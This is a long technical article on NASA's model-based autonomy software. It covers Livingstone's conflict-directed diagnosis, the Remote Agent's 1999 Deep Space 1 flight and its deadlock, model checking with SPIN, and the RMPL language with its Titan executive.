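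The result changes if the accelerometer can fail too. Suppose it has a probability of 0.01 of failing and reading zero. The first valve, the second valve and the accelerometer then each have a 33 per cent probability of being the only failed part, and combinations of failures account for the remaining 1 per cent. This leaves a one in three chance that the engine is firing normally, and switching to the other engine would then waste two pyrotechnic valves. Pell and colleagues note that a spacecraft's sensors are typically no more reliable than the hardware they measure, and that each extra sensor adds mass, power use and cabling.

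### Conflict-directed best-first search

With two valves, a program can write out every combination. With 80 components it cannot, so Livingstone uses conflict-directed best-first search for both of its tasks. The method resembles the one de Kleer and Williams used in Sherlock. The program keeps an agenda, a list of candidates in order from best to worst, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take the best candidate off the agenda and check it against the constraint.
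2. If it passes, record it as a solution, and stop if there are enough solutions. Otherwise, add its successors to the agenda. A successor is a candidate that differs in the value of one variable and is no better.
3. If it fails, find a conflict, a part of the candidate that is enough to cause the failure. Add only those successors that do not contain the conflict.

In the two-valve case, the search starts with both valves open, which has a probability of 0.9801. The model predicts thrust but the sensor reads zero, so the candidate fails. The conflict consists of "first valve open" and "second valve open", so every successor the program adds must change one of the two. This gives the two single failures, which both pass the check. If the search continues, it next tries their common successor, in which both valves are stuck.

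The conflict helps little here because only one combination contains it. But suppose the spacecraft has 78 other components, each with a 0.02 probability of failing, and none of these failures could stop the thrust. A plain best-first search would test the candidate with no failures and then each of the 78 single failures, because these are more probable than a stuck valve. It would reject all 79 before reaching a correct candidate. With the conflict, the program rejects only the first candidate and then tests the valve failures.

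Williams and Nayak state that the search still generates all the solutions in the right order, despite skipping so much. In their refined version, each candidate that leaves the agenda adds at most two new ones, so the agenda never holds more candidates than have already been checked.

The same procedure finds the repair, using cost instead of probability. The lowest-cost option is to send no commands. If the left engine is blocked and fuel can reach the right one only through a closed pyrotechnic valve, this option fails, and the conflict is the decision not to fire that valve. The program can then skip every set of commands that doesn't fire the valve, however low its cost.

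### Checking one candidate quickly

To keep each check in the search fast, Livingstone translates the plant model into clauses, statements that at least one of several things is true. One clause might be "the valve is not open, or there is no pressure behind it, or fuel flows." Once the program has established that the valve is open and there is pressure behind it, only the last option remains, so fuel must flow, and it uses this conclusion in other clauses. This procedure, called unit propagation, is fast because it involves no guessing.

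Unit propagation can also miss valid conclusions. From "A or B" and "A or not B" it follows that A is true, but unit propagation doesn't infer this because both clauses still have two options open. Livingstone could therefore accept a diagnosis that a full logical check would reject. Muscettola and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in their models, where causes lead to effects with few feedback loops, and that adding a few carefully chosen clauses can let unit propagation draw the missing conclusions.

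GDE's records for each value can grow exponentially. Livingstone works on one candidate at a time and records only how it reached each conclusion. When it finds a contradiction, it traces these steps backwards to obtain the conflict. A later version also reused conclusions that remained valid from one candidate to the next, which made the program about ten times faster in early experiments.

### Results of the Saturn test

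The model of the spacecraft had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, which allows up to about 10⁴³ combinations of modes. It used 3,424 propositions, which are the elementary statements that can be true or false, and 11,101 clauses. Williams and Nayak ran seven failure scenarios on a Sparc 5, a workstation of the time:

| Scenario | Diagnoses checked | Repairs checked | Diagnoses kept | Seconds to diagnose | Seconds to find a repair |
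|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRU | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| EGA preaim | 7 | 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ACC | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| BPLVD | 5 | 8 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| EGA burn | 7 | 11 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| ME hot | 6 | 13 | 2 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Acc low | 16 | 20 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

The paper gives only these labels. "ME hot" presumably means that the main engine is overheating, and the EGA is the engine gimbal actuator, which points the engine. The program never had to check more than 16 diagnoses or 20 repairs, and diagnosis and repair together took between 3.1 and 11.6 seconds. A spacecraft can tolerate that delay in an hour-long window, but a fault that causes damage within a second or two would still need a preset response.

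The number of diagnoses kept matters more to anyone who has to trust the program. Livingstone was left with two or three in each of the seven scenarios because the spacecraft had too few sensors to tell them apart, so the program had to choose a repair without knowing exactly what had broken.

Williams and Nayak also tested mode estimation by itself on ten standard digital circuits. Each component could be working, stuck at 1, stuck at 0 or in an unknown mode. For each circuit they ran 20 trials with a random fault and an input that would reveal it. The program stopped after ten diagnoses, or when the next one was 100 times less likely than the best. The smallest circuit, the largest and the slowest give an idea of how the work grows:

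| Circuit | Components | Clauses | Candidates checked | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c17 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 0.1 |
| c3540 | 1,669 | 4,608 | 140 | 113.3 |
| c7552 | 3,512 | 9,656 | 71 | 61.5 |

From the smallest circuit to the largest, the number of components grows almost 600-fold, but the number of candidates grows only fourfold. Most of the extra time goes into the checks, which take much longer in a large circuit. The trials ran on an older workstation, a Sparc 2, so their times are not directly comparable with those of the Saturn test. Each trial also had only one fault, so the results are weak evidence of how the search would perform with several at once.

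### What a developers' simulation can establish

The complete Remote Agent brought the simulated spacecraft into orbit in October 1995. Williams and Nayak report that it succeeded despite half a dozen or more failures, some of which were unexpected bugs in the simulator. The bugs were a better test than the planned failures because no one had prepared the model for them. The run also showed that a general program could search a model of this size fast enough to be useful during a manoeuvre, which many AI researchers had doubted. Philip Agre and David Chapman, for example, had written in 1987 that proving theorems was "out of the question" for systems that must react quickly.

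The prototype did not show that the mission needed such a program. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* explains that Cassini could already switch to its spare engine during the arrival, and that its own software would then restart the same command sequence and calculate how much braking remained. Cassini's designers had built this ability for one manoeuvre of one spacecraft, and the Remote Agent's attraction was that its method could be reused elsewhere. But the prototype had also handled only one short scenario, and it did not address how people on the ground would work with the software or how the software would perform over a long mission.

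A simulation is also a poor test of whether the model matches the spacecraft, because the simulator and Livingstone's model both depend on people's understanding of the hardware. If both omit the same leak path or sensor delay, the program can pass the test and fail in space. The simulator also returned its readings after all the commands had taken effect, as the assumption of simultaneous steps requires, but real hardware may return readings sooner.

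According to Muscettola and colleagues, the spacecraft engineers who dealt with the team asked most often and most insistently how anyone could be sure that the software would do what it promised and nothing else. The team answered that engineers who know the hardware can read and correct the models without being experts in AI, because the models are separate from the search. This is an advantage over thousands of lines of conventional code, but an engineer who has approved the model of every valve and driver has still not checked what 11,101 clauses will imply together after an unusual series of commands and readings. In *Simulation-Based Verification of Livingstone Applications*, Lindsey and Pecheur trace the problem to the number of situations that such software must handle, which is far more than ordinary testing can cover. They describe Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that explores many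 of these situations automatically, again in simulation.

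## Deep Space 1, 1999: the first flight and its deadlock

Livingstone first flew on Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine. In May 1999 the Remote Agent, the software from the Saturn simulation, controlled the probe for about 35 hours in two sessions. No AI system had controlled a working spacecraft before. The Remote Agent dealt with all four faults that engineers simulated, but the first session ended early because the agent locked up while the ion engine was running.

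The Remote Agent was meant to run the whole mission. In March 1997 the project rebuilt its flight software on the Mars Pathfinder probe's and reduced the agent to an experiment of at most six days. Ron Garret, who designed the programming language for the agent's executive, blames management in the CoRecursive interview *LISP in Space*. Four teams from three institutions had built the components, and nobody was in charge of integrating them. The work cost $8 million from the 1995 prototype to the flight, according to NASA's full report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000).

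### From two goals to a stream of commands

For the flight, the agent had only two standing goals: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's position, and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner turned these into a schedule. The probe found its position by photographing asteroids, so the planner got the targets from the navigation software, then scheduled the pictures and the turns to point the camera. Its model listed what each activity required. Thrusting, for example, took 2,416 watts and a fixed attitude, and the engine had to be in standby immediately before and afterwards. A typical plan contained 15 to 25 activities and took the probe's 20 MHz processor 50 to 90 minutes to produce.

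The executive broke each activity into commands when it was time to carry it out. It treated a goal as a state to maintain. If the camera had to stay on for an hour, the executive "locked" that property. If the camera then went off, the executive interrupted the tasks that relied on it and tried to restore the power.

Livingstone's model for the flight had 57 components, compared with 80 in the Saturn simulation. The 57 included twelve power switches, a position sensor for each switch, and eight thruster valves. The model included no failure mode for the three power buses, which distribute electricity, because the team considered such a failure too unlikely and too catastrophic to be worth diagnosing.

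A fault could pass through two loops. If the executive commands the camera's switch to turn on but no current flows, Livingstone reports its diagnosis to the executive, which then requests a repair. Livingstone returns one command at a time, such as a repeat of the first command or a device reset, and checks the result before returning another. The planner leaves some slack in the schedule, so a quick repair does not disturb the plan.

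If every repair fails, Livingstone reports that the camera is unusable, and the second loop begins. Later activities may depend on the camera too, so the executive discards the rest of the plan and puts the probe into a standby state. The planner then makes a new plan to achieve as many goals as the remaining hardware allows. Unlike safe mode, this standby ends without help from Earth. But planning takes 50 minutes or more, so the second loop would be far too slow to save a braking burn after a fault.

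Repairs can also interfere with each other. On Deep Space 1, one electronics board served both the mechanism that points the engine and the one that turns the solar panels towards the Sun. Resetting the board could restore contact with the engine mechanism, but it would also interrupt control of the panels. A repair program therefore has to take into account everything the spacecraft is doing. Muscettola and colleagues had argued that the spacecraft must do this reasoning on board, because a long mission can produce too many combinations of failures for anyone to prepare a response to each.

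### One command to stop the agent

The project kept a simple way to take back control from the agent. The Remote Agent Experiment (RAX) manager, a small program in the conventional flight software, carried every message between the agent and the rest of the spacecraft. Either the ground or the onboard fault protection could shut the agent down with a single command. The manager would first cut off the agent's messages and then end the agent's program. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that this safeguard did much to persuade the project to accept the experiment.

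Conventional fault protection also remained active. The team set the agent's thresholds slightly lower so that the agent would detect a fault first and have a chance to deal with it. If the agent took too long, fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault in the usual way.

With this arrangement, the agent could harm the probe in only two ways: by using too much memory, processor time or radio capacity, or by sending an improper command. Engineers tested the first danger with a script that used up those resources. To guard against improper commands, specialists in each subsystem reviewed the commands from the normal scenarios, and a program checked them against the flight rules. However, a review of normal scenarios couldn't cover a repair that Livingstone might put together in a situation nobody had tried.

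### Testing on the ground

The most realistic test equipment was scarce and slow. The team could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the best testbeds. It therefore ran most tests on cheaper machines.

| Testbed | Equipment | Speed | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Ordinary workstations, the team's own simulators | 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Babybed and Radbed | Ordinary and flight processors, the team's own simulators | Up to 7 times real time | Over 300, repeated for six releases |
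| Papabed | Flight processor, the project's simulators | Real time | 10 |
| Hotbench | Flight computer and some spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| DS1 Testbed | Flight computer and some spare flight hardware | Real time | 2 |

The agent communicated with the flight software through the same interface on every testbed, so the team expected results from the cheap testbeds to hold on the better ones. That expectation is reasonable for the logic of a diagnosis or a plan, but less safe for timing, which depends on the processor, the operating system and whatever else is running.

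Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months by testing on the lower-fidelity machines. Bernard and colleagues give a lower count of 580 formal problem reports over two years, and Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give 100 to 200 bugs over 18 months. Developers often fixed bugs without filing a report, which may explain part of the difference. Of the 580 reports, 233 concerned the planner, 100 the executive and 85 Livingstone. Bernard and colleagues call Livingstone the most stable of the three, partly because its technology was mature and partly because its task hardly changed during the project.

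From January 1999, a board of senior team members examined each proposed software change line by line and voted on it. The board received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Even a small change altered software that had already passed several rounds of tests, and the team no longer had time to repeat them all. So the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and keep the flight away from the conditions that would trigger it.

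The flight scenario also changed late. The team had prepared a 12-hour trial and a six-day main test. In March 1999 the project asked the team not to switch the camera off, because of possible temperature effects, and to limit thrusting to about 12 hours so that the probe would reach an asteroid in July. The team compressed the main test into two days and kept one of its simulated faults, a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, active throughout so that the agent could never turn the camera off.

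The shorter schedule left less slack between activities, so the planner more often had to undo earlier choices and try others, and it sometimes ran out of time. The earlier tests had missed such cases for two further reasons. They allowed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. They also covered every pair of parameter values, but one of the failures depended on three values at once.

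It was too late to redo the whole test suite, so the team concentrated on the moment when a fault might force the planner to start again. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, and each could be a starting time. The engineers worked out 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change and ran 88 tests at, near and between them. They found two more bugs and concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan in time for about 0.5 per cent of starting times, or around 14 minutes in two days. They accepted the risk and prepared a procedure for carrying on if the planner failed.

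### 17 and 18 May: an engine left running

On 6 May the probe went into safe mode because of an unrelated problem, and recovery took a week. That left one week for the experiment, so the project skipped the 12-hour trial and went straight to the two-day test.

Confirmation that the test had started reached Earth at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May. The team soon became alarmed because the planner was undoing far more of its choices than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under what seemed to be identical conditions. It still produced a correct plan. The engineers later found that the file of asteroid targets on the probe differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that the planner was robust, but admit that their unease resembled the objections of people who distrust autonomous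 software.

The simulated camera fault came next. The agent tried several times to turn the camera off, concluded that the switch was permanently stuck, and made a new plan that left the camera on and drawing power. The probe then turned towards its asteroids, took pictures while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realized that the agent had not sent the command to stop the engine. The probe was healthy and in no apparent danger, and most of the agent was still working, but the plan was no longer advancing. The engineers investigated by sending low-level commands to the executive. Garret recalls that they asked for a list of all running processes and what each was waiting for. One was waiting for something that should already have happened. The team then ended the session, having met about 70 per cent of its objectives.

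### Two threads waiting for each other

By late afternoon the engineers had found the cause. The executive ran many threads, sequences of instructions that take turns on the processor. Two of them had to alternate, each waiting for a signal from the other. Before going to sleep, the first thread checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived while it was busy. This check was supposed to prevent it from missing a signal, but there was a tiny gap between the check and the sleep:

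1. The first thread checks the counter, finds no new signal and prepares to sleep.
2. Before it can do so, the processor switches to the second thread. This thread sends its signal and then waits for a reply.
3. The first thread resumes. It has already made its check, so it goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come and gone.
4. Each thread now waits for the other, and neither can continue.

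Programmers call step 2 a race because the outcome depends on which thread runs first. The final state is a deadlock. The remedy is to make the check and the sleep a critical section, a piece of code that the processor must finish before it switches to a competing thread.

The race condition never caused a deadlock on the ground, although the team had run the program about 3,000 times, according to Nicola Muscettola, one of the agent's developers, in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). If each run had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadlock, the probability of 3,000 clean runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The chance was therefore probably below 1 in 1,000, but only under the timing conditions of the testbeds. Timing was different in flight, and the deadlock appeared within a day.

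Garret designed the executive's language so that programs written in it could not deadlock, and he recalls a formal proof of this. The proof assumed that programmers would use only the language's own constructs. According to Garret, the flaw got in when one programmer couldn't make those constructs do what he needed and called a lower-level function instead. Garret blames himself for never having told the programmer not to.

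Garret tells the story from memory, and parts of it conflict with NASA's reports. He says the team freed the stuck agent by sending it the missing event, and that the scenario then continued. *Very Remote Debugging* repeats a popular version in which the engineers repaired the code while it was running on the spacecraft. According to both NASA reports, the team stopped the session. It wrote a patch but never sent it to the spacecraft.

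Engineers diagnosed the deadlock with the help of data from the agent. Its stream of messages let them rule out several explanations at once, and JPL's announcement credited it with providing all the clues. Livingstone could not have diagnosed this failure itself, because its model covered switches, valves and other hardware but had no component for the executive's threads.

### 21 May: a new scenario without the patch

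In about ten hours on Tuesday night, the team designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30 per cent of its objectives and tested it with the patch. The project accepted the scenario on Wednesday but refused the patch because the team had not tested it enough. The software therefore flew again with a known fault that could stop it at any time.

This repeated the change board's earlier reasoning, and it was defensible. A hurried correction to the executive might have introduced a worse problem, while everyone now understood the deadlock and had a procedure ready in case it recurred. The estimate that it probably would not recur was weaker, because it rested on experience with the ground testbeds, which had failed to predict the first deadlock.

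The new session began on Friday morning and included three simulated faults. In the first, an electronics unit stopped communicating over the data bus, the shared line that connects the probe's devices, and the agent restored contact by resetting the unit. In the second, a sensor gave a false reading, and Livingstone correctly attributed the fault to the sensor rather than the device it measured.

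Finally, a thruster valve appeared to be stuck closed. No sensor detected this directly, so Livingstone inferred it from the direction in which the probe seemed to be drifting out of its attitude, using a model of which way each thruster pushes. Livingstone could not determine which of two valves was stuck, but switching to a control mode that used other thrusters would work in either case. In the Saturn simulation, too, Livingstone usually had to choose a repair while two or three diagnoses remained. Here such a repair worked on a real spacecraft, though the fault was simulated.

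The same session also produced an unplanned failure. As the ion engine started up, a message about its state disappeared somewhere between the flight software and the agent. Without confirmation that the engine had moved to its next stage, the agent stopped the start-up sequence. Nayak and colleagues call this response correct, and it was, given what the agent had received. But the engine's actual state now differed from Livingstone's estimate of it. The difference was harmless, and the agent completed the rest of the scenario. Nine months later, the team still did not know why the message had disappeared.

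This small incident is at least as important for model-based diagnosis as the deadlock. Livingstone's model allowed for broken sensors, but not for a correct reading that never arrived. The team knew of this weakness before the flight and could have removed it by resending each monitor value at regular intervals, but considered that beyond the scope of an experiment.

### What the objectives measured

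The team reported that it had met all of its objectives, which were lists of abilities to demonstrate at least once. Livingstone had to confirm that commands had taken effect, use its model to detect, isolate and repair a failure, and accept corrections from the ground. The flight therefore showed that the planner, the executive and Livingstone could work together on a real spacecraft's computer, using at most 32 megabytes of memory and less than half of the processor's time. It also showed that a general diagnostic program's results could lead to commands in space without a person approving each one.

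The flight did not show how often the diagnosis would be right. Engineers injected all four faults by feeding the agent false monitor readings that made healthy equipment appear to have the chosen failure. A real fault may produce readings that flicker, arrive late or contradict each other, which makes them harder for the monitors to classify. The injected readings were clean and avoided much of this difficulty. The camera test was even more artificial because the agent did not actually issue the commands to the switch. The team had also chosen all four faults in advance, included them in the model and rehearsed them on the ground.

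The agent's developers also watched it around the clock, while copies of the planner and of Livingstone ran on the ground for comparison. When the agent stopped, people noticed within hours, investigated and ended the session. Nobody could have done this for a probe out of contact for a week. Conventional fault protection would still have protected the spacecraft, but the mission's plan would not have advanced, and in this case the engine would have kept running.

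The deadlock was in the executive, so it is not evidence against Livingstone's reasoning. A conventional multithreaded program could contain the same mistake. This would only partly reassure a mission manager, because a correct diagnosis is useless if the program that should act on it has stopped.

### Model checking before and after the flight

Two years earlier, Havelund and colleagues, another group at NASA Ames, had found the same kind of mistake in a different part of the executive. They examined some of its core services in April and May 1997 with SPIN, a model checker. A model checker takes a simplified version of a program and tries every order in which its threads can take turns, whereas an ordinary test runs the program once, with whatever timing happens to occur. If an order breaks a stated requirement, the model checker prints the steps that led to the violation.

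Havelund and colleagues reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model. The model covered the table of locked properties, such as "camera on", and a background thread that compared the table with the spacecraft's actual state. The group stated two requirements. A task had to release all its locks before it ended, and if a locked property failed, every task that relied on it had to end.

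Using SPIN, Havelund and colleagues found five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only wasted time by running some code twice. One of the three was the same gap between check and sleep, this time in the background thread, which could therefore miss a failed property. They recommended putting the two steps in a critical section, which the code that failed in flight also needed.

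The warning didn't prevent the deadlock because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study, in a part of the executive that nobody model-checked. The group had set out to evaluate the method. It hadn't been asked to verify the whole agent and didn't have the staff to do so.

After the deadlock, the same group asked how quickly it could find the error without being told where it was. It received the executive's source code on Friday 21 May. Some members picked out about 700 suspicious lines and gave them to their colleagues without saying what they suspected. The colleagues wrote a simplified version in Java, and a new tool, Java PathFinder, translated it for SPIN. By Sunday morning SPIN had found the deadlock.

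This was a good result, though not quite a blind test. The group had heard that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members of both halves noticed that the code resembled the error from 1997. They narrowed the search by reading the code, then used the model checker to prove their suspicion right. Havelund and colleagues likewise describe the model checker as a means of answering focused questions.

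Model checking can find an unlikely order of events as easily as a common one. The 1997 searches each covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took no more than 20 seconds. A state records the position of every thread and the value of every variable. Building the model took 12 person-weeks, and running and interpreting the checks took about another week.

Most of that effort went into making the program small enough. Each additional thread or variable multiplies the number of states, and a counter that can rise without limit makes it infinite. In the model of the flight error, the group had the counter run from 0 to 2 and then start again. This shortcut can hide mistakes, because three new signals in a row would return the counter to its old value, as if no signal had arrived. The group later built a tool that replaced such counters with true-or-false statements, such as whether two counters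 are equal. The tool used automated proof to ensure that the simpler program could still do everything the original could.

Even a complete search covers only the simplified program and the stated requirements. In 1997, Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally, and they acknowledge that these may have left out some errors. A model checker that finds no deadlock in the executive also provides no evidence that Livingstone's description of a valve is correct.

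Bernard and colleagues recommended formal verification for the executive and the other general-purpose programs, because a proof takes a lot of work but could serve many missions. The models would change with every spacecraft, and the team named checking them as one of its biggest challenges. Even a small change had required laborious analysis, because different parts of a model could rest on unstated assumptions that contradicted each other. In some cases the team left the model unchanged and added a flight rule to keep the spacecraft out of the situation that called for the change.

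## Programming an orbit insertion: the RMPL language and the Titan executive

The Remote Agent's planner, executive and diagnostic program each used its own modelling language, so engineers had to describe the same spacecraft several times, and the descriptions could become inconsistent. *A Reactive Model-based Programming Language for Robotic Space Explorers* (Ingham, Ragno and Williams, 2001) proposed a single language, RMPL, for both the model of a spacecraft and the program that controls it. *Model-Based Programming of Intelligent Embedded Systems and Robotic Space Explorers* (Williams, Ingham and colleagues, 2003) described the full language and Titan, the executive that runs it. Titan was then running on mission scenarios for NASA's Mercury probe MESSENGER.

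A conventional control program reads sensors and sends commands. To fire an engine, the programmer must work out which valves to open, which drivers must be on, which readings would confirm success, and what to do about each failure. In RMPL the programmer can write "Engine A = Firing", either as an instruction or as a condition to test. This is a hidden state, because no sensor measures it directly and no single command achieves it. Titan uses the plant model to infer such states from the readings and to find the commands that achieve them.

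### Two engines and a camera

The main example is a spacecraft that must fire one of two identical engines to enter orbit. Exhaust could contaminate the optics of its science camera, so the camera must be off first. An accelerometer measures thrust, and another sensor shows whether the camera's shutter is closed. In plain words, the program contains these instructions, which all run in parallel:

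1. Heat both engines to standby and turn the camera off.
2. When engine A is in standby and the camera is off, fire A. Abandon this instruction if A has failed.
3. When A has failed, B is in standby and the camera is off, fire B.
4. End the program as soon as either engine is firing.

Titan runs the program in cycles. In each one, it combines the goals of all the active instructions into one configuration goal, sends one command to move the spacecraft towards it, estimates the new state from the sensors, and checks which conditions now hold. At the start, the goal is to have both engines in standby and the camera off. Once the engines are warm and the shutter sensor has confirmed that the camera is off, the goal becomes "Engine A = Firing", and Titan opens the valves one command at a time.

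Suppose an inlet valve of engine A sticks closed. From the flow and pressure readings, Titan identifies the valve as the most likely cause and searches for another way to fire A, such as repairing the valve. If there is none, it infers that A has failed. The third instruction then takes effect, and "Engine B = Firing" becomes the goal. Engine B is already warm, so it can fire without waiting to heat up.

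The programmer still had to name engine B as the backup, but did not have to list the valve, driver and sensor faults that might make it necessary. With a more abstract goal, "Spacecraft = Thrusting", Titan would also choose the engine.

The program also has a gap, because it ends once an engine is firing. If engine A failed ten minutes into the burn, the program would not start engine B. A mission could close this gap by using RMPL to specify a condition that the executive must monitor throughout the burn but, as in any other language, a programmer would have to notice the gap first.

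### The belief update

Williams and colleagues define the plant model as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the command, and "partially observable" means that the sensors reveal the state only indirectly. The process has these parts:

- states s, each of which gives a mode for every component
- commands μ and observations o
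- the probability P(s | r, μ) that command μ takes the plant from state r to state s
- the probability P(o | s) of observing o in state s
- a probability for each possible initial state
- a reward for each state, which might be higher for states that use less power.

Mode estimation keeps a belief state b, a probability for each state the plant might be in. In his doctoral thesis, Ingham (2003), in *Timed Model-based Programming*, writes out the update in two steps, which in simpler notation are:

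b′(s) = Σᵣ b(r) × P(s | r, μ)

b″(s) = b′(s) × P(o | s) / Σₜ b′(t) × P(o | t)

The first step predicts the probability of each state s by adding up the probabilities of reaching s from each state r, weighted by the current probability of r. The second step corrects the prediction by multiplying each state's probability by the probability of the actual reading in that state, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

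As in Livingstone, P(o | s) is 1 for a state that predicts the reading and 0 for one that contradicts it. Williams and Nayak had not specified a value for a state that does neither. In that case, Titan can treat all m possible readings as equally likely and use 1/m.

A valve and its driver illustrate the update. At the start, the driver is on and the valve is closed. In the first step, the only possible change is that the driver fails in a way that a reset would fix, which has a probability of 0.01. In the second step, the computer sends "open", and the valve has a 0.01 chance of sticking closed. The flow sensor, which we assume is working, then reads zero.

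| What happened | Predicted probability | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Driver worked, valve opened | 0.9801 | 0 |
| Driver worked, valve stuck | 0.0099 | 49.75% |
| Driver had failed, valve healthy | 0.0099 | 49.75% |
| Driver had failed, valve stuck | 0.0001 | 0.50% |

The probabilities in such models are good for ranking explanations but not for predicting reliability. The example's engine has a 0.01 chance of failing at each step. If a step lasted one second, the engine would have about a 50% chance of failing within 69 seconds, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5.

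### Why Titan tracks only the likeliest trajectories

According to Williams and colleagues, a realistic model has about 80 components with three modes each. That allows 3⁸⁰ states, or about 10³⁸, and the full update would need a probability for each. On Deep Space 1, diagnosis and repair had a tenth of the processor's time, and new sensor values arrived every second.

Most of these states would also be useless to know about. When a spacecraft seems to be working, any combination of its parts could still have broken in some new way without yet showing a symptom. The readings rule out very few such combinations, so a program has to separate the plausible states from the merely possible ones.

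Like Livingstone, Titan therefore uses conflict-directed search to follow only the most likely trajectories (sequences of states over time), and it stops when it runs out of time. For most applications, it checks fewer than a dozen candidates.

The valve example shows how this can lead to a wrong diagnosis. If Titan could store only one state after the first step, it would keep "driver on", with a probability of 0.99, and drop the failed driver. When the flow sensor then read zero, a stuck valve would be the only explanation left. Titan would assign it a probability of 1, even though the diagnosis has about an even chance of being wrong. Keeping two states would avoid the error here, but no fixed number is enough for every case.

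Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and report that the approach has proved extremely robust on deep-space probes, launch vehicles and Martian habitats. They give no count of correct and incorrect diagnoses, so the claim is hard to assess.

### From a goal to a set of valves

Titan divides mode reconfiguration between two programs. The goal interpreter chooses a state that satisfies the configuration goal. Burton, a planner Williams and Nayak introduced in 1997, then finds the commands to reach that state.

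The goal interpreter searches for the reachable state with the highest reward. Suppose the goal is "Spacecraft = Thrusting" and the right-hand inlet valve of engine A has just stuck closed. The interpreter first tests the present state, which gives no thrust. The conflict is that neither engine has its right-hand inlet valve open. Engine A's valve cannot move, so the interpreter next tries a state in which engine B's is open. This fails too, because other valves on the way to B are still closed, so the interpreter opens them in later candidates. It reaches the best state after fewer than ten tests. In that state, the valves that were still open on engine A have been closed to keep propellant from escaping through the disabled engine.

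### Closing a valve through its driver

Livingstone had relied on ready-made routines for opening and closing valves. Williams and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty lies in those routines. A command to a valve may have to pass from the computer through a bus controller, a data bus and a bank of drive electronics, and each must be working. Several valves may share one driver, so switching the driver off at the wrong moment can block a command meant for another valve.

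Suppose the valve is open, its driver is off, and the goal is to have the valve closed and the driver off again to save power. If the driver fails just after it comes on, Burton issues these commands:

| Driver | Valve | Next command |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Open | Turn the driver on |
| Needs a reset | Open | Reset the driver |
| On | Open | Close the valve |
| On | Closed | Turn the driver off |
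| Off | Closed | None, because the goal is reached |

Burton sends only one command at a time and waits for mode estimation to report the result, so it can respond to the driver's failure without having planned for it. If the driver works the first time, Burton doesn't reset it.

Titan can respond quickly because a compiler does most of the computation before flight. The compiler first removes indirect effects from the model. For example, it changes a valve's rule from "opens when it receives an open command" to "opens when the driver is on and the computer sends 'open'". For a spacecraft model of 12,000 clauses, one part of this process took about 40 seconds on a 1990s workstation. The compiler then builds a table for each component, listing the conditions and command for moving from any current mode to any desired one. With 80 components of three modes each, the tables have at most 80 ×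 3 × 3 = 720 entries in total, whereas a single table for the whole spacecraft would need an entry for each of its 10³⁸ states.

The separate tables work only if the components don't depend on each other in a circle. The valve depends on the driver but not the reverse, so Burton can deal with the valve first and switch off the driver afterwards. If a battery needed its heater to be on and the heater needed the battery, no such order would exist. If an order exists and nothing further fails, Burton never undoes an effect that is still needed, never starts on a goal it cannot complete, and takes a roughly constant average time per command, though its sequence may not be the shortest.

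### Acting on the likeliest state

Burton plans as if the spacecraft were in the state that mode estimation ranks most likely. Williams and colleagues call this greedy and acknowledge that a command suited to that state could do damage if the spacecraft is in another. To limit this risk, they allow only reversible actions, meaning mode changes that later commands can undo, except when repairing a failure. A repair is formally irreversible because no command leads back to the failed mode, but forbidding repairs would defeat the program's purpose.

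They give firing a pyrotechnic valve as an example of what the rule excludes, and leave that decision to a human operator or to a planning program that considers the longer-term consequences.

This would have mattered in the simulated arrival at Saturn, where closed pyrotechnic valves isolated the backup engine. Firing the valves doesn't repair a broken component, so under Titan's rule the recovery would need approval from outside Titan. Saturn was blocking contact with Earth, so only an onboard planner could approve the recovery, and the Remote Agent's planner needed most of an hour to produce a plan. The rule makes a wrong diagnosis less dangerous, but it can also prevent the only action that would save the mission.

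A reversible action can still do harm. The definition concerns modes, so a valve that opens and closes again has returned to its original mode even if propellant escaped in the meantime. Shutting down a healthy engine is reversible if the engine can restart, but the spacecraft may be unable to make up the lost minutes of braking. The exception for repairs also depends on the diagnosis it is meant to guard against. If the program wrongly diagnoses a unit as failed, resetting that unit counts as a repair, even if the reset disturbs other equipment, as it could have on Deep Space 1.

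Livingstone had the opposite policy, looking for one set of commands to suit every likely state. Williams and colleagues object that different states often require different commands, so that no single set will do. The two policies can be compared on the valve example, where a stuck valve and a failed driver are equally likely. We assume that engine B has a driver of its own, and add a leak as a third case:

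| Situation | Livingstone's policy | Titan's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Engine B is available | Switch to B. This works under both diagnoses, but half the time a reset would have been enough. | If Titan assumes a driver fault, the reset works half the time. Otherwise it loses time before switching to B. |
| Engine B has already failed | No action works under both diagnoses, so there is no recovery. | If Titan assumes a driver fault, the reset restores thrust half the time. |
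| Propellant is leaking from the line to A or the line to B, and one engine must keep firing | Closing either line is wrong under one diagnosis, so the leak continues. | Titan closes one line. Half the time it shuts off the healthy engine and leaves the leak. |

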